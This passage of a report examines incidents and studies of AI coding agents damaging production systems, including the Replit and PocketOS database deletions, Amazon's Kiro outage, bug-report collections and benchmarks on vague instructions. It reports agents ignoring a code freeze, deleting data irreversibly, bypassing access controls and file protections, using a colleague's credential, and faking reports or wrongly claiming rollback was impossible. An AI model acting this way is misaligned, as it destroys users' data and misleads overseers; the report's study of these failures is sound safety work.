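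Crane and Abdelwahab also give different accounts of the token. Crane says PocketOS created it to add and remove custom domains and had no warning that it could delete volumes. He says every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab writes that this token covered the whole account, but that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or to one environment within a project. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

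Abdelwahab and Crane both have a point. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, whereas Crane wanted a token that was also limited in what it could do. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion, but a company would normally manage its customers' web addresses in production, and a token confined to production might not have prevented it.

Another Railway customer had made a similar mistake on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and using the same API operation to delete the wrong one, which held the production data. The customer writes "I deleted" and mentions no agent. In a related thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent.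 The case supports Crane's complaint about the API, because a person could make the same mistake. It doesn't fully excuse the agent, because the customer had at least decided to delete a volume, and nobody at PocketOS had.

### Amazon's Kiro and an outdated wiki

Amazon launched its coding agent Kiro in July 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reported that an AWS service had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

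A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervening, and called the result "entirely foreseeable". Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it.

Around February 20, Amazon published a reply that GeekWire called unusually pointed. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in only one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times had placed it in mainland China. Amazon said that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.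 Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Neither Amazon nor the employees explain what Kiro was supposed to fix or what information it had. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is an ordinary repair when engineers keep the configuration as code, and it may do no harm if nobody is using the environment. Nobody outside Amazon can judge whether the action was technically sound without knowing whether Kiro had information showing that customers relied on this environment.

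Amazon's argument explains why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but might well have tried something less drastic first. Neither side offers evidence about what an engineer would have done. The two sides disagree less about the remedy. The employees had pointed to the missing second approval, and after the incident Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production.

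The employees also described an earlier outage. Three of them said it involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that Amazon's engineers had used before Kiro. Amazon told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the other incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, but its published reply called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements can both be true if the outage hit an internal system that Amazon doesn't count as part of AWS. Neither side gives a date, a duration or the name of the system, so the incident adds little to the evidence.

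On March 11, Amazon published another correction of the Financial Times, which had suggested that AI-written code caused several outages of Amazon's shopping site (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). Amazon said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

This is a clear case of outdated context, although a person rather than an agent took the action. Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread too far. But the error began with an outdated wiki page, and an AI tool treated the page as current and passed its information to the engineer. Amazon blames only the engineer and the systems, but a reviewer could also reasonably blame the page or the tool.

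### Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent 12 days building an application with a Replit coding agent. On July 18, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that Replit had deleted the entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown". A code freeze is an order not to change anything.

In the other cases, the agent lacked a fact about the system that would have changed the right action. Here, by Lemkin's account, the agent already had an instruction that ruled the action out, so missing information about load or dependencies wouldn't explain its behavior. In a post quoted by The Stack, Lemkin asked how anyone could use the tool in production "if it ignores all orders". He also accused it of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV.

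The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the database to an earlier version, would not work. The rollback worked, and he recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and did not blame Lemkin. He offered a refund and promised a postmortem. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation would have protected the data whether the agent ignored the freeze, misread it or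 no longer had it in its context, but it doesn't address Lemkin's complaint that the agent disobeyed him.

### The outages of November 2026

People can also blame AI for outages it didn't cause. On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email and Teams services failed worldwide. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for only the second time since September 11, 2001. On November 16, a disruption at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments for hours.

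That evening the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that he believed AI was responsible. He was passing on the theory of a contact in the technology industry whom he wouldn't name (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). Mullin described programs that write code and fix themselves (Edwards, 2026, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). He compared them to a change in the plans for a house, where altering one thing alters everything else.

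This resembles the mechanism Patil describes, and it could happen, but Mullin offered no evidence that it did in these outages. In the same interview he called them "all individually unrelated". The organisations involved gave other explanations.

The most detailed account, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), traces the outage to a hidden software defect in its gateway servers, which pass traffic to the email service. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions then coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. When servers failed, the system automatically redistributed their traffic. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) puts the loss of capacity at 14%. Price's *Microsoft reveals hidden bug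 behind global Outlook and Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding. Microsoft said that AI agents played no part in the outage.

The FAA said a flood of data on its network had destabilised old equipment and disrupted radar and communications at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. Officials linked the flood to work at a site in Arkansas, where the agency was replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable. Some people had suspected SMART, a new AI system that the FAA was rolling out. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reported that officials and the company that designed SMART denied any connection. SMART analyses schedules and weather and sends recommendations to people, who decide what to do with them, so it does not control flights. Chase blamed a software bug.

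AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Recent models have found thousands of security flaws in existing software, and companies are hurrying to fix them. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the outages occurred because companies were patching on a much larger scale than before. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) makes the same point, though its headline blames AI for the outages. But if engineers break a system by hurriedly patching a flaw that a model found, no agent has acted on production. Patching also doesn't obviously explain the FAA's cabling work.

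These explanations come mostly from the organisations whose systems failed, and some experts don't accept them as complete. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid and shared the intuition of Mullin's contact. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained in KTBB's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything". These doubts are good reasons to ask for more evidence, especially from Chase, which gave few details, but they aren't evidence that an agent was involved.

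### How far the cases support the theory

The cases differ in how much the agent, or the AI tool advising an engineer, could have known.

| Case | What should have stopped the action | Could the AI tool have known it? |
|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | The state file now listed production | Yes, the agent had unpacked the file itself |
| PocketOS | The volume held production data | Probably, by looking it up or asking |
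| Kiro | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Amazon's shopping site | The wiki was out of date | Perhaps not, if nothing on the page showed its age |
| Replit | A code freeze was in force | Yes, by Lemkin's account |

The wiki case is the only one in which the tool may have had no way to discover the missing fact. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agents could probably have found what they needed with one more command or question. These cases are therefore mainly evidence of agents failing to check, and they offer little support for Patil's claim that some context is beyond any machine's reach.

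The four agent cases are also direct deletions. In each, one decision by one agent caused the damage, which didn't spread through retries or overloaded servers. PocketOS's customers, for example, suffered because their data was gone. None of the cases involves a remediation agent that set off a cascade. The clearest cascade here is Microsoft's November outage, which came from a software defect and conventional traffic management. For now, the case for Patil's scenario rests on what researchers know about overload and on Patil's own testimony.

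This doesn't show that such cascades are rare, because deletions are much more likely to become public. When a database disappears seconds after an agent's command, the owner knows what happened and whom to ask. After a cascade, the log may contain no record of the agent, as Patil points out.

An incident is also more likely to become widely known if the owner has an audience. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days. Grigorev writes a newsletter, and more than 100,000 people have signed up for his courses. The Kiro outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper. A small company with no audience and no employees willing to talk may tell no one about an outage, and people rarely write about an agent running Terraform without trouble. Four cases can't show how often agents cause damage, or whether they do so more often than people with the same access.

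Most of the accounts come from people or companies with something at stake. Crane was consulting lawyers when he wrote his. In its reply, Railway recommends its own agent tools as the safer choice. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the outage on user error. Some of the Amazon employees who spoke to the Financial Times were sceptical of AI tools, and Amazon was closely tracking how many of its developers used them.

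Grigorev's account is the easiest to trust on blame, because he had an excuse and didn't use it. But his two versions differ in an important way. In the blog post, he asks the agent to identify the duplicates and wants only those deleted. In the later interview, he recalls explicitly telling it not to touch production and to show him the list before deleting anything. If he gave that order and the agent deleted resources without showing him the list, it disobeyed him as well as missing a fact. He would then share the blame with the agent, though he doesn't suggest that in either version.

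## Incident collections and surveys

Researchers have collected hundreds of failures from public bug reports and their own test runs to find out which mistakes agents typically make. Several companies have also surveyed engineers.

### A study of 547 failures

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines harm that coding agents caused during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. The study began with 16,586 GitHub issues from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure, and 789 passed. Three people then read those and discarded setup errors, feature requests and bugs that did no operational harm, leaving 547.

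The first author drafted a list of failure types from 185 research papers and 118 of the issues, then trained two annotators to use it. Their labels matched the author's almost perfectly in two test batches, with Cohen's kappa scores of 0.93 and 1.00, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other trained readers would probably sort the reports similarly. But the reports are users' own accounts and rarely include a trace of what the agent did, so the labels can't reflect details that users left out.

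One incident can have several labels. The most common label was breaking an explicit instruction (221 incidents), followed by destructive operations such as deleting files (134) and getting around access controls (100). The paper names deception, meaning an unsupported claim to have done something, as the fourth main risk, with 86 incidents. However, its table shows 89 incidents of "contextual forgetting", in which an agent loses track of the state of its work.

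The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents (nearly 60%) as high or critical. High means severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and critical means immediate, irreversible harm. One critical case began when a developer asked Claude Code to set up Azure infrastructure for a small dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the prices. Six months later the developer had a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. The agent lacked facts it could easily have looked up, but its choice didn't cause an outage.

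Al Hasan and Biswas counted 411 incidents with system degradation, 170 with data loss and 101 with security breaches. One incident can appear in several of these totals. The totals include damage to a developer's own machine as well as to live services, so the 411 incidents are not all outages.

Bug fixing and setup or configuration together account for over 65% of the incidents. About two thirds of the failures in each of these tasks were of high or critical severity. Documentation accounts for only 46, possibly because developers ask agents to write documentation far less often than to fix bugs. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate how likely each task is to fail. Their data therefore do not establish their claim that the risk of catastrophe "scales directly with environmental autonomy", though it is plausible that an agent with permission to change things can do more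 harm.

### How many failures involved missing context

The study also labels the factors that contributed to each incident.

| Contributing factor | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gave too little weight to an instruction | 244 | 44.6% |
| It treated a sensitive file or component like any other | 141 | 25.8% |
| It acted on a false picture of the system (hallucination) | 136 | 24.9% |
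| It misconfigured a tool or interface, often without checking the environment | 134 | 24.5% |
| It made an error disappear without fixing the cause | 122 | 22.3% |
| It failed to retrieve the true state of the system | 105 | 19.2% |
| It mistook a harmless task for a policy violation | 15 | 2.7% |

Of these labels, failure to retrieve the true state, with 105 incidents, is the closest to "missing context", though none matches it exactly. Al Hasan and Biswas also link hallucination to outdated or unverified context, and misconfiguration to agents that rely on their training instead of examining the system. The three labels overlap, so adding them would count some incidents twice. At least 136 but fewer than 375 incidents have one or more of them. Missing or unverified context may therefore have played a part in anywhere from a fifth of the incidents, counting only failures to retrieve the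 true state, to about two thirds.

One incident is labeled both retrieval and hallucination. An agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file and didn't look at the production code. It concluded that the login process was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. "I would have broken a working production system," the agent wrote afterwards. The 547 incidents include this one even though it was a near miss.

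The agent could have found the missing fact here too, as it could have at DataTalks.Club and probably at PocketOS. The study has no label for facts that no tool could have supplied, such as a promise made to a customer, and users filing bug reports against a coding tool would have little reason to mention them.

Neglected instructions are more common than any of the context labels, which suggests that many of these agents had the relevant rule and broke it. However, the paper describes rules as dropping out of the agent's "active context", so some agents may no longer have had the rule, and readers can rarely tell from a bug report. Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 incidents more closely and attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the software around it, but that sample is too small to settle the question.

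Agents may be getting better at keeping track of their work. Contextual forgetting made up 16 of 99 failure labels in October 2025, but only 7 of 179 in December. Longer context windows could explain the drop, but the researchers couldn't test this because many reports don't name the model version. The data end in January 2026, so they are weak evidence about the models companies use now.

Resource exhaustion, the category closest to an overload, has only 14 incidents. In one, an agent saw a process using 401% of a processor core's capacity and started more background servers. This resembles Patil's scenario on a small scale, except that this agent had the crucial reading.

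### Faults in the agents' own software

An agent can also fail because of a bug in the program around the model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of 385 from 13,602 bug-related issues and fixes in 40 open-source agent projects. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28%) and outside software that had changed since the project was written (22%). Many of these faults stop an agent before it can do any harm. For example, one project couldn't be installed on Windows because it depended on a library that didn't run there.

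Some of the faults could leave an agent with incomplete context, though. One project hid the errors from a failed deletion, and another stored the wrong times in an agent's memory. An agent may then treat a failed deletion as successful or an old reading as new, and take the wrong action even if the model reasons correctly from what it received.

Shah and colleagues also asked 145 practitioners to rate how relevant the fault types were to their work. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had encountered. These results support using the list as a vocabulary, but they don't show how often each fault occurs in production. The fault sample also comes from closed issues and merged fixes, so it favours problems that a programmer can solve by editing the project's code and would rarely include one such as a restart at the wrong moment.

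The third collection comes from platforms on which people build a workflow by connecting nodes on a screen. A node might call a model, look something up or choose between branches. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 307 failures from ten workflows on two such platforms, Dify and Coze. The researchers produced 293 of these by running test inputs and took the other 14 from users.

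The decisive error in a failed run is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In 32% of the failures, this step was at a different node from the one where the failure appeared. The share was about 40% for errors that began at a model or agent node and 45% for those that began at a node that controls the order of steps. In one example, a user received a travel plan that didn't fit the time available and had to trace the problem back through seven connections to a planning agent whose prompt was too vague.

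In any collection of bug reports, users describe what they saw go wrong. If a third of errors begin somewhere else, some users will blame the wrong component, and a researcher who has only their reports may repeat the mistake.

Unlike the other two collections, this one has a known number of attempts. The researchers ran 1,387 test inputs, and about a fifth failed. The failure rate ranged from 13% in code generation to 62% in program repair. These rates come from tests the researchers chose, where a failure usually meant a wrong answer and none caused the loss of a database.

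### Outages without agents

Large services had many outages before language models had access to them. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh et al., 2022) examines 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams. About 40% came from bugs in code or configuration, and the rest from infrastructure, deployments and dependencies on other services. Engineers ended roughly 80% of the incidents without first fixing code or configuration, for example by rolling back a release, adding capacity or moving traffic elsewhere.

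Companies now give remediation agents some of these same jobs, so the baseline is a reason to use agents as well as a reason to worry about them. A quick operational change often works, and an agent may make it sooner than a person who has to be woken up.

Ghosh and colleagues classified incidents by what failed in the service, while Al Hasan and Biswas classified them by what the agent did wrong, so comparing the older figures with the newer ones can't show whether agents have made outages more common. If an agent released a faulty configuration at Microsoft Teams, Ghosh and colleagues would record a configuration or deployment problem, while Al Hasan and Biswas might record that the agent broke an instruction.

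### Surveys of engineers

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey in which 81% of engineering leaders reported a production incident or outage linked to their organisation's use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, a company that sells debugging software, paid for the survey, and the research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The respondents were 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical software, surveyed in July and August 2026.

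The leaders reported incidents "linked" to AI tools, which is a weaker claim than the headline's, that AI code causes outages. They were also describing whole organisations, and a large company makes so many changes that even a low failure rate will produce at least one incident in six months. Suppose every company released 1,000 AI-written changes in that time, each with the same independent chance of causing an incident. For 81% of companies to have at least one incident, that chance need only be about 1 in 600. With 10,000 changes per company, it would be about 1 in 6,000. The published figures don't include the number of changes, or how many companies had an incident linked to code that people wrote.

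Other vendors have found similar results. Qodo, which sells tools for checking code, commissioned Censuswide to survey 500 Americans for *The AI Coding Paradox*. It reports that 89% of engineering organisations have had an AI-related production incident, and Qodo concluded that companies need more automated checks. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% of respondents reported more incidents once AI-generated code shipped, and 96% considered monitoring, which New Relic sells, essential. Lightrun, which sells tools for debugging in production, surveyed 200 operations leaders for *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) and found that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production.

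Four surveys found that AI-written code causes trouble, and despite their sponsors' commercial motives, this is some evidence that it does. It is weak evidence of how much trouble the code causes, because the sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to put in the headline.

Faulty code is also a different problem from an agent's live action. When an agent writes code, a company can review it, test it and release it to a few users first. The code then runs as ordinary software, and a defect can be present for a long time before the right conditions trigger it. Woodruff (2026) notes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that the defect behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 had been in production for more than three months. The faulty lines stay in the company's records, where engineers can find and correct them.

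A survey about AI-written code would miss an incident in which a remediation agent restarted a service at the wrong time. A restart takes effect immediately, and its safety depends on the load at that moment, so testing it in advance proves little. There may also be no faulty line of code to find afterwards.

In Undo's survey, 93% of the leaders also said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. A remediation agent that acts on a wrong diagnosis could try to fix something that isn't broken. The published figure doesn't show how often these misdiagnoses happened or whether anyone acted on them.

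### Why no rate follows

GitHub's issue tracker can't be used to calculate an outage rate because it doesn't record the number of outages or the number of opportunities for them, such as the number of actions agents took in production. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July. Agents may have become more dangerous that month, but the same rise could also have occurred because twice as many people used them or because users became more willing to complain.

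Reports also come disproportionately from people who use coding agents heavily, since they have more chances to see one fail and probably know where to report it. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the large share of incidents from a few tools, such as Claude Code, to the tools' popularity and busy issue trackers. They also expect their collection to underrepresent companies, which often deal with failures internally. Those companies run many of the production systems most relevant to this report.

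The count also depends on the kind of failure. Patil noted that a team may log an overload as a restart or a full connection pool without mentioning the agent. Nobody then files an issue against the agent, so the outage never enters a collection of AI incidents.

This can distort comparisons between kinds of failure. If agents caused 100 deletions and 100 overloads, and people recognised and reported the agent's part in 80 of the deletions but only 8 of the overloads, deletions would look ten times as common. That is about the ratio of the 134 destructive operations to the 14 cases of resource exhaustion, so the reports alone can't show whether the real ratio is ten to one or even.

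The collection may also overcount, since it includes near misses and a user may blame an agent for a fault that was already there. These errors wouldn't predictably offset the missing overloads.

The collections show that agents cause serious harm during ordinary work, often without checking facts they could have checked. Someone designing a safeguard can use the collections as a list of incidents to prevent. To estimate how often agents cause outages, a company would have to record every action its agents take in production and compare that record with all its outages, including those nobody blamed on an agent. Microsoft may be able to do this for the agents on its own services.

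## Experiments with underspecified instructions

An experiment, unlike a collection of bug reports, can also count the instructions that agents carry out without trouble. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) gave coding agents routine operations tasks in 2,208 wordings and recorded what the agents changed. Many of the wordings were as vague as the ticket shop's "delete the old test instances". The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers only one kind of missing context, the unclear instruction.

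### One task in 32 wordings

The benchmark has 69 task families, such as restarting a deployment, silencing an alert or deleting stale branches (separate lines of work in a code repository that developers no longer need). Each family draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. The branch task, for example, is based on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

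Within a family, the files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, and only the instruction changes. Intent clarity has four levels, and the vaguer ones drop the explanation and add hints that the system is live. Target certainty also has four, from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects. Blast radius has two, because the instruction places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production one. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings for each family. For the branch task they might run like this (the wordings are illustrations, not the benchmark's own text):

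| What the instruction leaves unclear | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Delete the branch login-2024 from the sandbox repository. We merged it in March and nobody uses it." |
| The target | "Delete the old branch from the sandbox repository. We merged it in March and nobody uses it." |
| The target and the intent | "That old branch is still in the sandbox repository." |
| The same, with a large blast radius | "That old branch is still in the repository we deploy production from." |

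A program compares the system's state before and after each run, using the files, the command logs and any changes to services. If login-2024 is gone and nothing else has changed, the run is a safe success. If the agent deleted payments-2024 instead, it acted on the wrong target. If it removed login-2024 with a command that deletes every merged branch, it exceeded the scope. The scope label also covers a needlessly destructive command that happens to affect only the right branch. A run can receive both labels, and either one counts as overstepping.

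When the agent changed nothing, a language model classifies its last message as a question, a refusal, or a deferral (stopping with a plan, a report or a dry run). A human annotator agreed with 85 of 100 labels and found seven cases unclear.

In the last row of the table, the correct action is still to delete login-2024, even though the user hasn't asked for a deletion. An agent can get that right only by luck, so it should ask. But the test doesn't count asking as a safe success, so a low success rate on the vaguest wordings is partly a result of the scoring. The rate of overstepping is more informative than the success rate.

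### What the agents did

Ji and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, in five combinations. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, of runs where it acted | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
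| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 56 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 56 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 68 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |

The abstract puts the share of "runs" that crossed at least one boundary at 55.8–67.8%. That is the share of runs in which the agent acted. Claude Code with Haiku overstepped in 27.0% of all runs and succeeded safely in 21.4%, so it acted in 48.4%, and 27.0 divided by 48.4 is 55.8%. Of all scored runs, the agents overstepped in 27.0–46.3%, which is still a lot. (The paper also has a column for runs that neither succeeded nor overstepped, but it can't be right as defined. For OpenCode with Haiku, the three supposedly exclusive shares add up to 117%.)

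Unclear targets did the most harm. As the target went from a unique name to the vaguest phrase, the share of actions that were safe successes fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, and the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Agents acted only slightly less often when the target was vague (59.5% of runs, down from 70.9%). Together, these figures imply that overstepping rose from about 23% to about 54% of all runs. Vague intent mattered less, with safe successes falling from 50.9% to 29.4% of actions. These pooled figures are weighted towards DeepSeek, which had more scored runs than the others and acted most readily.

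Blast radius had almost no effect on whether agents acted, although under the expected-harm rule an agent should be more reluctant to guess when a mistake would do more harm. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one.

Agents exceeded their scope most often on the tasks most closely related to outages. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and in 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14–38% for the other kinds of task. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the shared mechanisms that these tasks use. Deleting a branch affects only that branch, while editing a routing rule can redirect traffic for services that nobody mentioned. The explanation is sensible, but the 77.2% figure should be treated with caution because the paper gives the number of infrastructure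 task families as seven in one place and three in another.

### Are the agents guessing?

Ji and colleagues conclude that vague instructions mainly make agents guess. The evidence for this is good when the target is unclear. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it, although they could have asked which one the user meant.

That description doesn't fit all five configurations, though. Haiku asked for clarification in 38–45% of runs, more often than it overstepped, while DeepSeek asked in fewer than 2%. Haiku also asked more often as the target became vaguer, so it was responding to the missing detail, but not reliably enough.

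Some of the overstepping may have nothing to do with vagueness. Even when the instruction named a unique target, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs where they acted. Those runs include instructions with vague intent, and Ji and colleagues publish no separate result for fully specified instructions, so their results don't show how often agents overstep when nothing is vague. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a similar benchmark, partly fills this gap by testing whether agents doing harmless tasks also take unrequested actions, such as deleting an old settings file that nobody mentioned. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, Claude Code did this in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the authorised scope and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. The review suggests that the agent may merely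 be matching patterns in the scope statement. A simpler reading is that the statement gave the agent information it needed, though under either reading, including it prevented the unrequested actions.

The blast-radius result is also hard to interpret. The vaguer levels of intent also include hints of a live system, so some of the caution agents showed there may have been a response to danger. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 42.0% of runs at the small blast radius and 47.1% at the large one, which the paper calls flat. An unchanged rate of action isn't always a fault, because an agent should carry out a complete instruction in production too. Results for vague targets alone, at both levels of blast radius, would be more conclusive.

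Still, a separate experiment with other tasks also found that the prospect of doing damage didn't make models more careful. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, while the other contains a single reason to stop, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 49.7%. Models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and in 61.8% of those that only asked for information.

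Liu and colleagues also tested tasks in which the reason to stop emerged only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen the reason in a tool's output and carried on, so more context would not have helped. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

#### The test conditions

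Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation prompts, so every command ran without a person seeing it first. This setup matches a remediation agent in autonomous mode, or a developer who has turned the prompts off, but not a team that reviews each change. An approver who knew which branch "the old one" meant could have stopped many of the errors, unless they were approving commands out of habit.

The agents ran real copies of lighter tools such as git. For services too heavy to run in each test container, including the Kubernetes tools that many companies use to manage deployments, they used simulations that reproduce the commands, output and error codes. The simulations show which object an agent chose, but they carry no live traffic, so a badly timed restart could not overload anything. The experiment therefore measures wrong or excessive actions, not outages. Ji and colleagues call their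 rates a lower bound, but the reasons they give suggest that real rates could be lower, because a real company has human approval and extra context that help to identify the target. Their comparison with PocketOS, where they say nothing in the instruction enforced the staging boundary, has the same limit.

An agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test. To avoid this, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user for up to three more exchanges. Across 900 of these continuations, none of the three tested models stated that it was in a test, and only five runs showed any suspicion. Average overreach was low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. When their own credential failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's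 in only 1–6% of runs.

However, behaviour varied a lot between situations. Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to treat a question such as "why is this slow?" as an order to change something. It also kept bypassing file protections after an explicit written ban, while the other two models stopped. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 1.50 on this test, although DeepSeek-v4 had overstepped in 46% of its UnderSpecBench runs. The two tests score different things, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume UnderSpecBench's rates are typical of everyday work.

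#### What people would do

UnderSpecBench has no human baseline, so it can't show whether agents guess more than engineers do. The nearest comparison is *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025), a study of 100 Minecraft dialogues in which one person tells another what to build. When a phrase such as "the previous one" could mean several things, builders almost never asked which was meant. They guessed, and corrected the structure later if they were wrong. Language models given the same conversations asked about such phrases more often than the people had.

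Guessing is reasonable in Minecraft because a misplaced block takes only a few seconds to fix. An engineer about to delete a database would probably ask for clarification more often, but that is an assumption until someone gives engineers the same 2,208 prompts.

### Asking when someone can answer

UnderSpecBench ends the run when an agent asks a question, whereas *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) lets agents question a simulated colleague. It uses 300 programming and database tasks that models could usually solve before three to five facts in each were removed or muddled. The agent can recover a fact only by asking the colleague the right question.

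The researchers score the agent's questions as well as its solutions. Precision *P* is the share of questions that target a real gap, recall *R* is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and the combined score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and finds four of five gaps scores under 15%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for them. On programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. It also needed to investigate the database to ask good questions. It found 61% of the gaps in its instructions with access to the database and 11% without.

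Newer models do much better. In the December 2026 ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra 65.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 38.3% and GPT-5.4 9.7%. The scores appear to be the share of all tasks solved within three attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged only about 24% in April, so the set-up may have changed, and it is safest to compare scores only within the same ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scores below Opus 4.6, so progress hasn't been steady.

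The HiL-Bench prompt also tells models that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that they should use the tool when they can't find something out. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 38.5% under those conditions, on tasks that are nearly impossible without asking, whereas DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of UnderSpecBench runs. The tasks differ, but it looks as if these models can ask and mostly don't unless prompted to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly found that models could often recognize ambiguous factual questions but rarely asked for clarification. When classifying the ambiguity, they also named unclear scope much less often than people did.

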